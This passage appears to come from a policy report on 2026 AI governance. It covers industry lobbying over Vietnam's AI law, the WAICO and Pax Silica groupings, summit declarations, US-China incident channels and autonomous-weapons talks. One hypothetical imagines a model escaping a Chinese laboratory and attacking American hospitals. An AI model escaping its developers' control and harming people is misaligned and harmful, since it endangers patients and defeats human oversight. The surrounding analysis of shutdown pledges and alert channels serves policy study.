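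BSA asked for a specific change to the AI law, and the next drafts included it. This is better evidence of influence than the timing of Vietnam's trade talks with Washington. But the US government was also pressing Vietnam about cross-border data that autumn, and the National Assembly had discussed the bill a few days before the new draft appeared. Either could have influenced the change more than BSA's comments did.

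### The rules for carrying out the law

In February 2026 the ministry gave the public six days, including a weekend, to comment on a draft decree and a draft list of high-risk systems. BSA (2026) objected that this was too short for a thorough analysis, but BSA still submitted five pages of comments.

BSA had its clearest success on incident reports. The draft gave companies 24 hours to make a first report on a serious incident involving a high-risk system. BSA asked for at least 72 hours, so that companies could establish the facts and decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. The final version, Decree 142, allows 72 hours for urgent incidents and longer for others.

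The government rejected other suggestions. BSA wanted to exempt medium-risk systems from incident reporting and to require reports only from the organisation using a system. The decree requires reports for every risk class, from both the provider and the organisation using the system. BSA also asked for at least five working days after a launch to notify the ministry of a system's risk class. It warned that if companies had to prepare the notice in advance, products would launch later in Vietnam than in countries without such a rule. The decree still requires notification before launch.

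The decree's labelling rules were a compromise. BSA opposed visible labels because people can easily remove them and the public might come to trust anything that lacks one. MLex reported that the decree kept the duty to label AI-generated content clearly but let the organisations that use AI choose the format.

### The request for a moratorium

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for a much larger concession, an 18-month moratorium, particularly on certification and enforcement. It made the request on 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's law took effect. CCIA argued that the detailed rules were unfinished and that Vietnam still had to build the capacity to carry out conformity assessments.

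CCIA cited the EU and South Korea as precedents. It had urged both to phase in their AI laws, and said its position was "reflected in their 18- and 12-month enforcement moratoria". It also argued that both laws showed that rushed implementation creates uncertainty and bottlenecks.

CCIA overstated the precedents. The EU's delay was still a proposal in February 2026, and the final delay for uses such as hiring and lending was 16 months. South Korea had suspended fines and fact-finding investigations, but the duties still applied.

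The campaigns for delay also had different results:

| | What companies sought | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More time before the high-risk requirements applied | Postponed the requirements themselves |
| South Korea | Suspension of the duties; in December 2026, a longer grace period | Kept the duties but suspended fines for at least a year |
| Vietnam | An 18-month moratorium | Kept the start date and the transition periods already in the law |

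European companies selling high-risk systems gained the most, because they have no high-risk duties until the new dates. South Korean employers are now requesting a longer grace period because they say the detailed rules are unsettled, much the same argument that CCIA made in Vietnam.

A delay in one country does not automatically justify a delay in another. The EU delayed its rules partly because its technical standards were late, and Vietnam's law does not depend on those standards. But Vietnam also had gaps, because Decree 142 and the list of high-risk systems both came after the law.

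### The letter of May 2026

Five American business groups wrote to Vietnam's prime minister, Lê Minh Hưng, on 20 May 2026, less than three weeks after the decree took effect. They were BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Chamber of Commerce in Hanoi, the Information Technology Industry Council and the US-ASEAN Business Council. In BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), they asked Vietnam to amend the decree and made these requests:

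- **New systems:** a transition period of 18 to 24 months from 1 March 2026, like the one for systems already in use, with no penalty for a first violation during that time.
- **The high-risk list:** enough public consultation before the government published or updated it.
- **General-purpose models:** no high-risk or medium-risk classification unless someone intended a model for a specific use in that class.
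- **Numerical thresholds:** no limits based on the number of users, geography, computing power or volume of data.
- **Standards:** permission to meet the high-risk requirements by following international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.
- **Labels:** invisible marks as an alternative to visible labels, an exemption for content that is obviously AI-generated, and responsibility for labels on whoever publishes the content.

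The groups objected to thresholds, arguing that size is a poor measure of danger because a system used in a single hospital may be more harmful than one with many users. They wanted officials to look at what a system can do, how independently it acts and where people use it. This argument is reasonable for everyday uses, but a company and a regulator can both check a numerical threshold, such as the computing thresholds for frontier models elsewhere.

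The groups also appealed to trade, reminding the prime minister of the framework that Vietnam and the United States had agreed on in October 2025 and warning that burdensome AI rules could create "avoidable friction for U.S. technology and digital service suppliers". They sent copies of the letter to the US embassy in Hanoi and the Vietnamese embassy in Washington. They did not mention tariffs, but Vietnam was negotiating over them at the time and had good reason to avoid a new dispute.

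### What did Vietnam accept?

Six weeks later, Vietnam's Prime Minister issued *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The table separates what the decree already contained from what came after the letter, because the letter cannot have caused what was already there.

| Request | Decree 142, before the letter | Decision 33, after the letter |
|---|---|---|
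| 18 to 24 months for new systems | No transition period | Until 1 March 2027 for listed systems launched by mid-February 2027 |
| General-purpose models not high-risk by default | Left to the list | No general-purpose models on the list |
| No numerical thresholds | Left to the list | One airport threshold; the central bank sets others |
| International standards | Equivalent standards accepted for technical documentation | No change |
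| Invisible marks instead of visible labels | Machine-readable marks, plus clear notices on misleading content | No change |

Vietnam gave new systems some extra time, but less than the groups wanted. Its deadline is six to twelve months earlier than the one they proposed, which would have fallen between September 2027 and March 2028. Companies that launch later also get less time to comply. A listed system launched on 15 August 2026 has six and a half months, while one launched in mid-February 2027 has two weeks. Decision 33 contains no exemption for first violations.

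A draft of the high-risk list covered systems that operated in two or more provinces or affected more than 50,000 users, according to LuatVietnam's *AI applications with great social impacts to face stricter oversight*. The final list has neither threshold, but it keeps one for software that allocates airport slots, which is high-risk only at international airports with more than five million passengers a year.

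Removing the numbers made at least one rule less clear. Software that offers pupils self-study material from unchecked sources is high-risk only if deployed "on a large scale". Under the draft, a company with 60,000 users would have known whether its software was high-risk, but now it has to guess. Numerical limits are also returning through the banking rules. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026) reported that in August the central bank was drafting a limit of 100 million dong (about $3,800) on transactions that AI could approve for individual customers without human oversight.

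According to LuatVietnam's account of the draft, officials meant to classify systems by purpose and context, not solely by their technology. They may therefore never have planned to put general-purpose models on the list, in which case leaving them out was not a concession.

The list became much narrower in other ways. The draft covered AI used to manage employment, diagnose illness and assess people for insurance, but the final list includes none of these uses. Its two health care entries cover surgical robots and similar machines. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the strictest duties apply only to listed systems, so companies providing diagnostic or recruitment software avoid them.

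This outcome fits the letter, which opposed treating entire sectors as high-risk and argued that software that only supports a human decision should generally not be classed as high-risk. Many entries now apply only when no person reviews the result. For instance, the entry on air traffic management excludes systems that only give recommendations. But some software is high-risk even though officials make the final decision, such as software that scores applications for benefits under Vietnam's ethnic policies.

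It is still hard to say how much the letter contributed. Several ministries worked on the list. It has 31 entries on transport and none on employment, which suggests that each ministry had a lot of influence over the entries in its own field. Vietnamese companies also stood to gain from a shorter list.

### Is there a good case for delay?

The industry's best argument is that companies cannot comply with rules that do not exist yet. A company that wanted to launch a medium-risk chatbot in Vietnam in May 2026, for example, had to notify the ministry through a portal that had not opened. The EU's missing standards created a similar problem.

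The argument is weaker for Vietnam's high-risk duties. These apply only to systems on the list, so no company had to meet them before the list took effect in August, although the delay made planning difficult.

The industry has offered less evidence on cost and investment. The May letter predicts that strict rules will delay products and discourage investment in Vietnam, but it does not estimate either effect. Delays are plausible because preparing the paperwork takes time. An effect on investment would be harder to show, since companies also choose countries for their wages, taxes, electricity and access to markets.

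The main argument against delay is that people lose protection in the meantime. If Vietnam had granted new systems 24 months, a hospital could have used a newly launched surgical robot until March 2028 before it had to meet the AI law's requirements. Kashyap points out that during a delay, banks and hospitals must still follow consumer protection law, data protection law and the terms of their licences. But he doubts that these rules adequately cover the risk of AI making bad decisions about people.

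Kashyap therefore accepts that governments may grant more time if they attach conditions. A hospital buying an AI system should obtain the supplier's test results and a list of known weaknesses. Its contract should require advance notice of updates, prompt incident reports and cooperation with inspectors, and should let the hospital stop using the system. If the supplier refuses to disclose enough, the hospital should do more of its own testing, use the system for fewer tasks or not rely on it. A large bank could probably negotiate such terms, but a small clinic dealing with a global software company might get them only if the government made them compulsory.

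Critics can also object that companies have better access to officials than the people affected by AI. ASEAN showed its confidential draft to some of the world's largest technology companies. BSA met officials of Vietnam's science ministry in Hanoi in March 2025 to discuss AI governance, six months before the ministry published its draft law, and CCIA has thanked Vietnam for its "close consultation with industry". A six-day consultation adds to this advantage, because an association with permanent policy staff can respond in time more easily than a patients' group or a trade union can. The longer consultations that BSA requested would also help those groups.

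## Are countries joining rival AI organisations?

Yes, but the rival organisations have little power over how their members regulate AI. China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group focused on the supply chain for AI and chips. Of the 21 countries compared below, nine have signed WAICO's founding agreement, seven have signed the Pax Silica Declaration and five have signed neither. None of the 21 appears to have signed both, but Kazakhstan, which is not in the comparison, has.

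### WAICO's members and powers

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. ANTARA, Indonesia's national news agency, published the full list:

- Asia: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, the Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
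- Latin America: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- Europe: Belarus, Russia and Serbia

Nine more countries joined WAICO's 29 founders within a month, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Seventeen of the founders are outside Asia, and neither Japan nor South Korea was among them, so WAICO is not an Eastern bloc. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* notes that India did not join either.

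The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. ANTARA places WAICO "under the United Nations framework", while China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system. China Economic Review's description seems more accurate, because an organisation can follow the Charter without belonging to the UN.

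WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a body for communications agencies in post-Soviet states. WAICO has set up a secretariat in Shanghai, but the Chinese ministry's announcement mentions no governing council, voting procedure or duty to change national law. Unless the agreement gives it binding powers, WAICO can recommend a standard but cannot make Brazil or Malaysia adopt it.

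China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). Such a treaty usually takes effect once a set number of countries have ratified it, but the Chinese announcements of July and November give no number. President Xi declared in July that WAICO existed. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that in November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, still described China as taking the lead in ratification and promised to help get the organisation running. WAICO may therefore have a secretariat and 38 signatories before its treaty takes effect.

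### Safety or development aid?

WAICO's official aims include making AI safe, but its announced work is mostly development aid. Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi made these promises on behalf of China rather than WAICO, though they fit the priorities Guo described.

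Neither Xi's promises nor the list of functions includes testing frontier models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Common technical standards could eventually cover both. For example, WAICO could turn parts of China's voluntary framework on loss of control into guidance for its members, but it hasn't announced plans to do so.

Development aid can still make AI safer. A health ministry with no AI specialists can't check whether a diagnostic system works on its own patients, and training would help. But training from China may also lead officials to prefer Chinese systems, which come with political limits.

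European researchers writing for CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, disagreed about how to judge WAICO. Veronika Blablová saw it as a competitor to rights-based AI governance, though for now "more aspirational than impactful". Another contributor thought it might be wrong to start by treating WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. Its first year of work should help settle this, because a training programme would affect members very differently from a technical standard.

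### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is looser than WAICO and has no founding treaty. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that Singapore's digital ministry called non-binding (MDDI, 2025). Pax Silica covers the minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres that AI needs. India signed in February 2026 and the EU in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

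In June 2026, 35 countries and other participants signed a separate statement that deals more directly with regulation, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, but the wording is softer than that. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "express our desire" for an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation, so a government could sign it and still fine companies for unsafe AI.

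In November, ten Pax Silica countries signed a further agreement on security, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that they wanted to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

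G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has already suggested how members could monitor AI chips. It proposed continuously tracking the location and use of American chips in its data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Inspectors now rely on periodic audits, which could miss chips moved or misused between visits. Similar technology might help governments check compliance with a future agreement on large training runs, but G42 proposed it to reassure the United States about its chips.

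Pax Silica's critics doubt its importance. CEPA's *Pax Silica* found the group's membership criteria unclear and its commitments vague. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, repeats the complaint that the group leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico, though he still rates it highly as a forum.

### The G7, the Council of Europe and the UN

Three other efforts deal more directly with the risks of AI than Pax Silica does.

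The G7 started the Hiroshima process in 2023, when Japan held the chair. It produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to test their models, reduce risks and watch for incidents after release. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme in which companies describe how they follow the code. Companies choose whether to take part, and the OECD cannot penalise them for poor answers. The process makes safety practices easier to compare without requiring any particular result.

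The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a legally binding AI convention. Countries that ratify it must make sure public authorities use AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the convention exempts national security. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a government or withdraw an AI system.

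Countries outside Europe can also join the Council of Europe's AI convention. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, and Japan signed in February 2025. Signatories take on the convention's duties only after they ratify it and it enters into force. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members.

The UN has the widest participation. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI without recommending policies. All UN members can attend the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither the panel nor the dialogue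 can make binding rules.

### Who has joined WAICO and Pax Silica?

The table covers the eleven Southeast Asian states, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and the six Gulf monarchies. It counts signatures on WAICO's founding agreement and on the Pax Silica Declaration, not ratifications.

| Countries | WAICO only | Pax Silica only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore | Thailand, Timor-Leste |
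| Japan, South Korea and India | None | Japan, South Korea, India | None |
| Brazil | Brazil | None | None |
| Gulf states | Oman | Qatar, UAE | Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 5 |

A few entries could be wrong, because the lists from ANTARA and Fudan University cover 37 of WAICO's 38 signatories and Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* omits about two Pax Silica countries. Bahrain also signed the American statement of June 2026. If signing it counted as joining a US-led body, Bahrain would move out of the last column, and more countries might turn out to have ties to both sides.

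The table does not show an East-West split, because Eastern countries have joined both organisations. Excluding China, seven have joined WAICO and five have joined Pax Silica. Security ties explain the pattern better than region does, since Pax Silica members Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are American treaty allies. But there are exceptions, as Thailand is also an American ally and has joined neither organisation, and India joined Pax Silica without such an alliance.

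A country's place in the AI supply chain also matters. Japan and South Korea make chips or the materials for them, and Qatar and the UAE have money and energy for data centres. WAICO offers more to countries such as Laos and Cambodia, whose governments want training and affordable AI. This explanation is imperfect, because Malaysia has a large chip industry but joined WAICO.

### Why did they choose differently?

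Indonesia wanted both technology and influence from joining WAICO. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister who signed for Indonesia, said that joining followed President Prabowo Subianto's instruction to speed up the development and use of AI. As a founding member, Indonesia can also help shape the organisation. Teuku Rezasyah, an Indonesian expert on international relations, told ANTARA that WAICO was part of China's effort to shape global AI governance, but that joining it fitted Indonesia's tradition of dealing with several major powers. Indonesia had signed a trade agreement with the United States five months earlier.

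Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration and has not ruled out joining WAICO. On 9 September 2026, its digital minister told Parliament that the government had been invited to join and would consider the invitation alongside its other ties with China. The minister said such initiatives should not be compared one-to-one because they serve different purposes (MDDI, 2026). Singapore holds a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China, and the minister sits on a UN agency's AI commission with members from both countries.

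Malaysia helped found WAICO after signing trade agreements with both powers, but its reasons are harder to trace. *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* (Hao, 2026) attributes the different choices of ASEAN members to their development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships. This explanation is plausible for Malaysia, which needs foreign investment and technology from both sides, but it is an outsider's interpretation.

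The Philippines has industrial and military reasons to work with the United States. Pax Silica could bring it investment in refining minerals and making electronics. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* adds that the grouping could alter regional security arrangements, particularly for the Philippines. Closer economic ties would strengthen an existing military alliance, which may matter more to the Philippine government than anything Pax Silica does about AI policy.

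### Blocs or open options?

The first evidence for blocs is that no country in the table has joined both organisations. American officials have also considered discouraging dual membership. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement against "duplicative initiatives" and arguing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

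The letter would reverse an earlier American position. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) reported that in January Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, had rejected a "purity test" for members that also worked with China. By August, China and the United States were both pressing Southeast Asian governments over the two powers' AI organisations. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) thought such pressure was not new but that the powers had become "much more prepared" to apply it in public, according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026).

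Kazakhstan is the clearest evidence that countries can still work with both sides. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* reports that the country's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the June statement in Washington. Three weeks later, he signed WAICO's agreement in Shanghai. Startmag also lists Kazakhstan as a signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration.

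Other countries maintain ties with both sides through different bodies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia helped found WAICO and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts. Georgia signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Vietnam joined WAICO while negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. A table covering only two organisations makes these countries look more committed to one side than they are.

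So far, countries appear to be keeping their options open rather than forming blocs. A bloc would require its members to give something up, and neither organisation is known to forbid membership of the other. This could change if the United States made leaving WAICO a condition of access to advanced chips, or if China reserved its best models for members. A country such as Malaysia, which depends on both powers, would then face a much harder choice.

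ASEAN would struggle to resist that pressure as a group. Singapore's minister confirmed that ASEAN had no position on WAICO or Pax Silica, and its members would have to agree on a position by consensus. Seven of them have now joined WAICO and two have joined Pax Silica.

### Has membership changed any AI law?

No AI law is known to have changed because a country joined WAICO or Pax Silica. Both are new, so the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence about the long run. But the dates rule out some tempting explanations:

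| Government | Joined | Relevant rule | Why membership did not cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | WAICO, July 2026 | AI law and list of high-risk systems | Vietnam had already issued both |
| India | Pax Silica, February 2026 | Labels and faster removal of synthetic content | India had published the draft in October 2025 |
| EU | Pax Silica, June 2026 | Delay to high-risk requirements | The Commission had proposed it before Pax Silica existed |

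Indonesia will offer a better test. It joined WAICO while its two presidential regulations were awaiting approval, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape*. If the final texts adopt a WAICO standard that was missing from the drafts, membership will be a plausible cause.

Pax Silica's members still have different AI rules, as the contrast between the EU and Singapore shows, and membership has not stopped them from planning stricter ones. Japan sent a senior diplomat to the June summit. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) describes the initiative's purpose as strengthening supply chains among like-minded countries. Five months after the summit, a Japanese government panel proposed penalties for providers of advanced AI.

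The evidence of influence on national policy is strongest for the Hiroshima process, because Japan's voluntary guidelines follow it. But Japan led the process from the start, so it was partly adopting its own ideas.

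## Is it law or rivalry that hinders agreement on AI safety?

Rivalry hinders agreement on AI safety more than differences in domestic law do. Governments with very different AI rules have signed the same declarations, and the United States and Britain have each changed position without passing a general AI law. Rivals can still agree on measures that require few concessions, such as warning each other about serious incidents.

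### Who signed at the summits?

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. No government at the summit publicly refused. The declaration warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not limit what anyone could build.

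In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement promising to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and is not known to have given a reason. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed a separate safety pledge for developers.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU were among about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The US government published no detailed objection to the text, but Vice President JD Vance raised both law and rivalry at the summit, saying that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and warning against partnerships with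 authoritarian governments.

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, brought the major powers back together behind a declaration. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the EU among those that endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The text was easy to endorse because it contained no concrete commitments. China endorsed it despite being, as TIME reported, "all but absent" from the summit.

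### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France tried for something more specific with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers frontier models, including the danger of losing control of them. The first six signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

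The developers that signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories committed to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The declaration is much vaguer about institutions and proposes only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

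US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign Macron's Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Neither government is known to have explained why it did not sign. Signing remains open, so those that have not signed may be delaying rather than refusing.

The table shows what six governments did. The Seoul column refers to the ministers' statement, and the Paris Call column to the list of 10 November.

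| Government | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Do governments with similar rules sign the same texts?

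Jurisdictions with similar laws agree on the declarations slightly more often, but the pattern is fragile. In the earlier comparison of five legal features, the EU matched South Korea, and the United States, Britain and Japan matched one another. These four pairs differ on an average of 1.0 of the five declarations, compared with 1.5 for the other eleven.

Much of this gap comes from China, which has unusual rules and did not sign two of the declarations. The EU's entry for the Paris Call is also debatable, because the EU did not sign but three of its members did. If the EU counted as a signatory and China were left out, the matching pairs would differ by an average of 1.25 declarations, slightly more than the 1.17 for the other pairs.

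Following one government over time is a better test. The United States signed in Seoul, refused to sign in Paris nine months later, and signed again in New Delhi. It had no general AI statute at the time of any of these meetings. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order shortly before the Paris summit, but both that order and the refusal depended on who was president. Britain also refused in Paris, then signed in New Delhi and joined the Paris Call, all without an AI law. Domestic law cannot explain these reversals, because it hardly changed.

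### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote. The United States drafted it, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. China's July 2024 resolution on helping developing countries also passed without a vote, as did the August 2025 resolution on a scientific panel and a global dialogue. These resolutions are recommendations, so a government risks little by letting one pass.

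The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the panel's 40 members. China and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel had not yet produced any findings, but the American delegate argued that it went beyond the UN's mandate. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had similarly rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in a speech to the Security Council in September 2025.

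The United States also changed its vote on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it supported a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, but in November 2025 it opposed a similar one, which 156 states supported in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia voted against both.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either country could check that the other was complying.

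The Geneva talks did not resume in 2025. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China's account mentioned AI as a possible area for cooperation, but the two governments announced no AI dialogue. AI came up again during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

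Formal talks resumed in September 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry as calling the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. At the White House that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump added that he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

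Bessent set out Washington's aims before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping people in control of the technology. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

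If, for example, a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American hospitals, a warning through the alert channel might keep Washington from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack by the Chinese state. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A warning would also reveal something about the model and its weaknesses to a competitor, so each side would be tempted to wait until it was sure.

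These agreements are limited, but they suggest that countries can cooperate without having similar laws. China requires companies to register public chatbots and the US federal government does not, yet the two countries still reached understandings about nuclear weapons and incidents.

### The decision on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate new rules.

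A coalition of 50 states led by Ireland wanted a strict timetable, with experts negotiating for 25 days in 2027 and delivering a draft protocol that year. Brazil, France, Germany, Italy and Mexico were in the coalition, but Britain did not back its statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. Russia has also long argued that existing law is sufficient.

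The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Russia first held up the agenda and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). After an all-night session, the conference settled on 21 November for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts have two years to write the instrument, but the conference did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

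Opinion on a treaty on killer robots did not divide East from West. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Washington and Moscow are adversaries with very different political systems, but both have large militaries that may want these weapons.

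The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, after the same convention failed to produce one. Most countries have since joined their treaty, but the United States and Russia have not. If those two also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might discourage other countries from using such weapons, but it would not bind two of the world's most powerful armed forces.

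### Is the problem a difference in values?

If different values were the main obstacle, democracies would mostly agree with one another, and their disputes would be with authoritarian states. China's absence from the Seoul statement fits this pattern, but at the Paris summit China signed the statement along with France and Germany, while the United States and Britain refused.

Some apparent conflicts over values may also be misunderstandings. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that mistrust between cultures comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. One of their examples is China's social credit system, which many Western commentators thought was a more unified surveillance system than it was. They recommended translating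 more key documents and exchanging more researchers.

Their paper also argues that countries can cooperate even where they really do disagree. Governments do not need common rules for every use of AI, and they can agree on a practical step for different reasons. An American official might support human control of nuclear weapons to protect democratic accountability, while a Chinese official might accept the same wording to protect the Party's authority over the army.

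Later policy documents partly support the first argument. Just Security compared the American and Chinese AI action plans of 2025 and found growing convergence in three core aspects of policy. China's 2026 safety framework also describes many of the dangers that worry Western researchers.

A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* read the same two plans and concluded that the divide "cuts deeper than policy". In this view, China treats AI as infrastructure that the state should direct, while the United States sees it as an economic engine driven by private companies. The difference is real, but it is more about who should run the industry than about whether a model should be able to escape its developers' control.

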